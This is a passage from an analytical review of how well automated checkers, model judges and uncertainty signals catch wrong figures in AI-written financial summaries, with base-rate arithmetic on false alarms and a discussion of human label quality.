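The checking model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on examples that GPT-4o labeled. Guo and colleagues tested it on 4,847 claims from answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. It caught 90.2% of the bad claims, and 92.7% of its flags were right. FActScore, a general claim checker, caught 79.3%, and 74.2% of its flags were right.

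Small errors were much harder to find. The share caught fell to 71.4% on 50 claims whose wrong value was within 5% of the true one. With so few claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 82%, but a fall is plausible and matters in practice. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's wrong debt figure for Exxon Mobil was only 1.3% too low. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% of the errors within 5%, but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number when a small error could have material consequences.

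About half of the false alarms involved hedged language, such as "may" or "approximately". Another 31% involved restated figures, where a company has revised an earlier number and the evidence contains both versions. A summary that gives the new figure is not wrong, though an analyst would want to know about the restatement.

Rewriting also introduced errors in 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims that Guo and colleagues evaluated. In one example, an answer gave a rise in operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. The system changed it to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1.

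In a four-week trial at one financial firm, 24 analysts used the system for 1,847 queries. They strongly preferred citations to the exact table cell, which let them verify a figure in seconds rather than minutes. Pointing analysts to the source may be a more realistic use for a checker than giving a final verdict, because the analyst still decides whether the figure is right.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

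A checker's usefulness depends heavily on how many figures are wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of figures that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong figures that the checker catches, and *f* the share of correct figures that it flags, then

share of flags that are real errors = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 5% of figures are wrong, and a checker catches 91% of them but also flags 6% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 figures, it flags about 46 of the 50 wrong ones and 57 of the 950 correct ones. Only 44% of the flagged figures are wrong, so an analyst who investigates every flag will spend most of that time on correct figures.

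These rates are assumptions, though they resemble FinGround's. Guo and colleagues report 8.6% false negatives and 6.1% false positives without defining either. The false-negative rate does not match their main results, in which FinGround caught 90.2% of bad claims and so missed 9.8%. The false-positive rate cannot be the share of correct claims flagged in that test. The published error rates by claim type imply that between 17% and 24% of the test claims were bad. If FinGround had flagged 6.1% of the correct claims, at most about 82% of its flags would have been right, well below the published 92.7%. The main results instead imply that it flagged roughly 2% of the correct claims.

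This table shows the share of flags that are real errors if the checker catches 91% of wrong figures:

| Share of figures that are wrong | Checker flags 6% of correct figures | Checker flags 2% of correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 92% |
| 5% | 44% | 71% |
| 1% | 13% | 31% |

Even at the lower false-alarm rate, a checker that does very well on a test full of errors would be noticeably less reliable on summaries with few errors. As models make fewer errors, a larger share of the flags will be false unless the checkers improve too. If the extra 8.3 points from the near-miss thresholds apply to correct figures, only about a quarter to a third of flags would mark real errors when 5% of figures are wrong.

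False alarms also add up within a summary. If a checker flagged 6% of correct figures, each independently, it would flag at least one figure in 52% of error-free summaries with 12 figures each. If it flagged 2% of correct figures, the share of summaries affected would be 22%.

### Model judges

A model asked to look for errors may report them whether or not they exist. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, gave models simplified financial statements from 43 large US companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. The main comparison used 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with one planted error. Fourteen models completed the test with a checklist of accounting relationships to examine:

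| Checker | Planted errors caught | Clean statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 52% | 0% |

Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every clean statement, so their perfect record on planted errors doesn't show that they can tell statements with errors from clean ones. Newer models did no better than older ones from the same companies.

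Most of the false alarms that Panda examined came from correct arithmetic on incomplete information. For example, GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other current assets. The checklist probably encouraged this mistake because it listed simplified sums, so the false-alarm rates might be much lower with another prompt. But a judge that sees only selected passages of a filing could make the same mistake when it checks a summary.

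When Claude Sonnet 4 got its perfect score, some of the planted errors had odd decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes flagged the decimals as suspicious. After Panda rounded the planted values, the model caught 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm.

Fixed rules avoid many false alarms but cover only what someone has programmed. When Panda doubled the number of rules to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

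The same AI judge can be too lenient on one task and too strict on another. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge answers to financial questions. On 357 long answers by AI agents, it accepted 120 of the 190 wrong ones. On 600 questions about subtotals in financial statements, it rejected 247 of the correct answers, about half of them. Error rates measured with this judge would have been far too low on the first set and far too high on the second.

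The paper's own system, which combines a model with fixed checks against the filings, accepted only 21 of the 190 wrong agent answers. But it rejected 65 correct answers, while the judge rejected 12, and it gave no verdict on 67 answers. The system could also use filing data that the judge was not given, so the comparison does not show how well a judge would do with the same evidence.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) introduced the subtotal questions and a stricter checker. The checker takes the inputs from XBRL, the tagged version of a filing, and the formula from a source other than the answer. A separate program then tests whether the answer follows from them. Across six answering models and three sets of questions, the checker accepted no answer known to be wrong. It again rejected some correct answers, in one case because it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with data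 for fiscal 2026.

Their results also show that a raw count of missed errors can mislead. On the subtotal questions, the model judge accepted 87 wrong answers from Qwen3-30B but only one from GPT-5.5. The published rates imply that Qwen3-30B gave about 232 wrong answers and GPT-5.5 gave three. The judge therefore missed a similar share of each model's errors, 38% and 33%, although three answers are too few to measure a rate.

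Checking against tagged data is promising for revenue, profit and other items in the financial statements. It would cover less of a typical summary, because companies do not tag most figures in the MD&A's prose. The checker would also have to work out which item and period each sentence refers to, whereas in these tests the question supplied both.

### Signals from the model's own outputs

A checker that doesn't need the filing would be convenient, but this approach did poorly on financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics*. The researchers, from the bank BNY, generated fictional financial texts of about 500 words, many with deliberate traps such as similar company names or figures of 3.2% and 3.7% close together. Models summarized each text ten times. A program then grouped the ten summaries by meaning and calculated

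semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of summaries in group *k*. If seven summaries share one meaning and three share another, the entropy is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If all ten share one meaning, it is 0, and the method sees no reason for suspicion.

In 99% of the cases with an error, all ten summaries fell into one group, so the entropy was 0. Changing a figure or swapping two names barely alters a summary's overall meaning, so the grouping may have put summaries together even when their figures differed.

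The researchers also tried token probabilities and combinations of the two signals. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an error than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5. With GPT-4.1-mini as the summarizer, semantic entropy scored 0.504, and the best method, based on token probabilities, scored 0.611. With GPT-5.4, the best method was a variant of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups. It scored 0.750, but only 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini, so an analyst could not know in advance whether it would work with a new model.

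The labels may account for some of the poor results. GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and a summary was labeled as wrong if either judgment found an error. This catches more real errors but also adds false ones. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of clean summaries each time, two independent judgments would wrongly flag 19%. The labels also covered other kinds of errors, such as invented causes and lost hedges, so the scores do not measure how well the signals find wrong figures specifically.

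### Why these checks cannot find a dropped figure

All of these methods check only what the summary contains, so they cannot detect a figure it leaves out. If the Harrow summary omits the impairment charge, a claim-based checker has no number to look up, and a method based on token probabilities has no token to flag.

Deleting suspicious claims can replace wrong figures with missing ones. FinGround has a mode that removes unsupported claims instead of rewriting them. On three sets of questions, the share of bad claims was the same in both modes, but overall accuracy was 71.2% with rewriting and 63.8% with deletion.

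A checker can find omissions only if it also has a standard for what the summary should contain. Guan and colleagues' system can reject an answer that omits a required fact because the question determines which facts are required. A request to summarize a 10-K doesn't determine which facts the summary must include.

### How reliable the human labels are

Researchers usually score checkers against human labels, but people miss errors too. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four widely used sets of summaries, none specifically financial, in which each summary has a single label, faithful or not. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but they suspected that annotators approve summaries that are mostly right.

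In a test, five models judged every sentence separately. On two of the four sets, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for only three judges.

The researchers then looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries people had labeled faithful in the four sets. An annotator reviewed up to 25 such summaries from each set and agreed that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five judges were unfaithful.

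Labeling errors like these can make a good checker look bad. If an annotator approves a summary with 11 correct figures and one wrong one, a checker that finds the wrong figure is scored as raising a false alarm, while a checker that misses it is scored as correct. Still, the models can't replace careful annotation. Measured against a person's sentence labels, the best of the five was wrong 10% to 14% of the time, depending on the set, and the weakest up to 29%.

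Labeling each claim separately, as in FinGround's test set, should reduce this problem, but financial experts can still disagree about what counts as an error. When three of them relabeled 200 of the answers, their consensus differed from GPT-4o's verdict on 12 (6%), mostly because of hedged language and restated figures. It is also unclear whose labels FinGround's main score uses, because the paper describes the test labels as the work of three experts but elsewhere presents the same score as agreement with GPT-4o. The 6% disagreement is larger than the 5% of figures assumed to be wrong in the base-rate example. With labels that uncertain, a test could not reliably tell a very good checker from a decent one.
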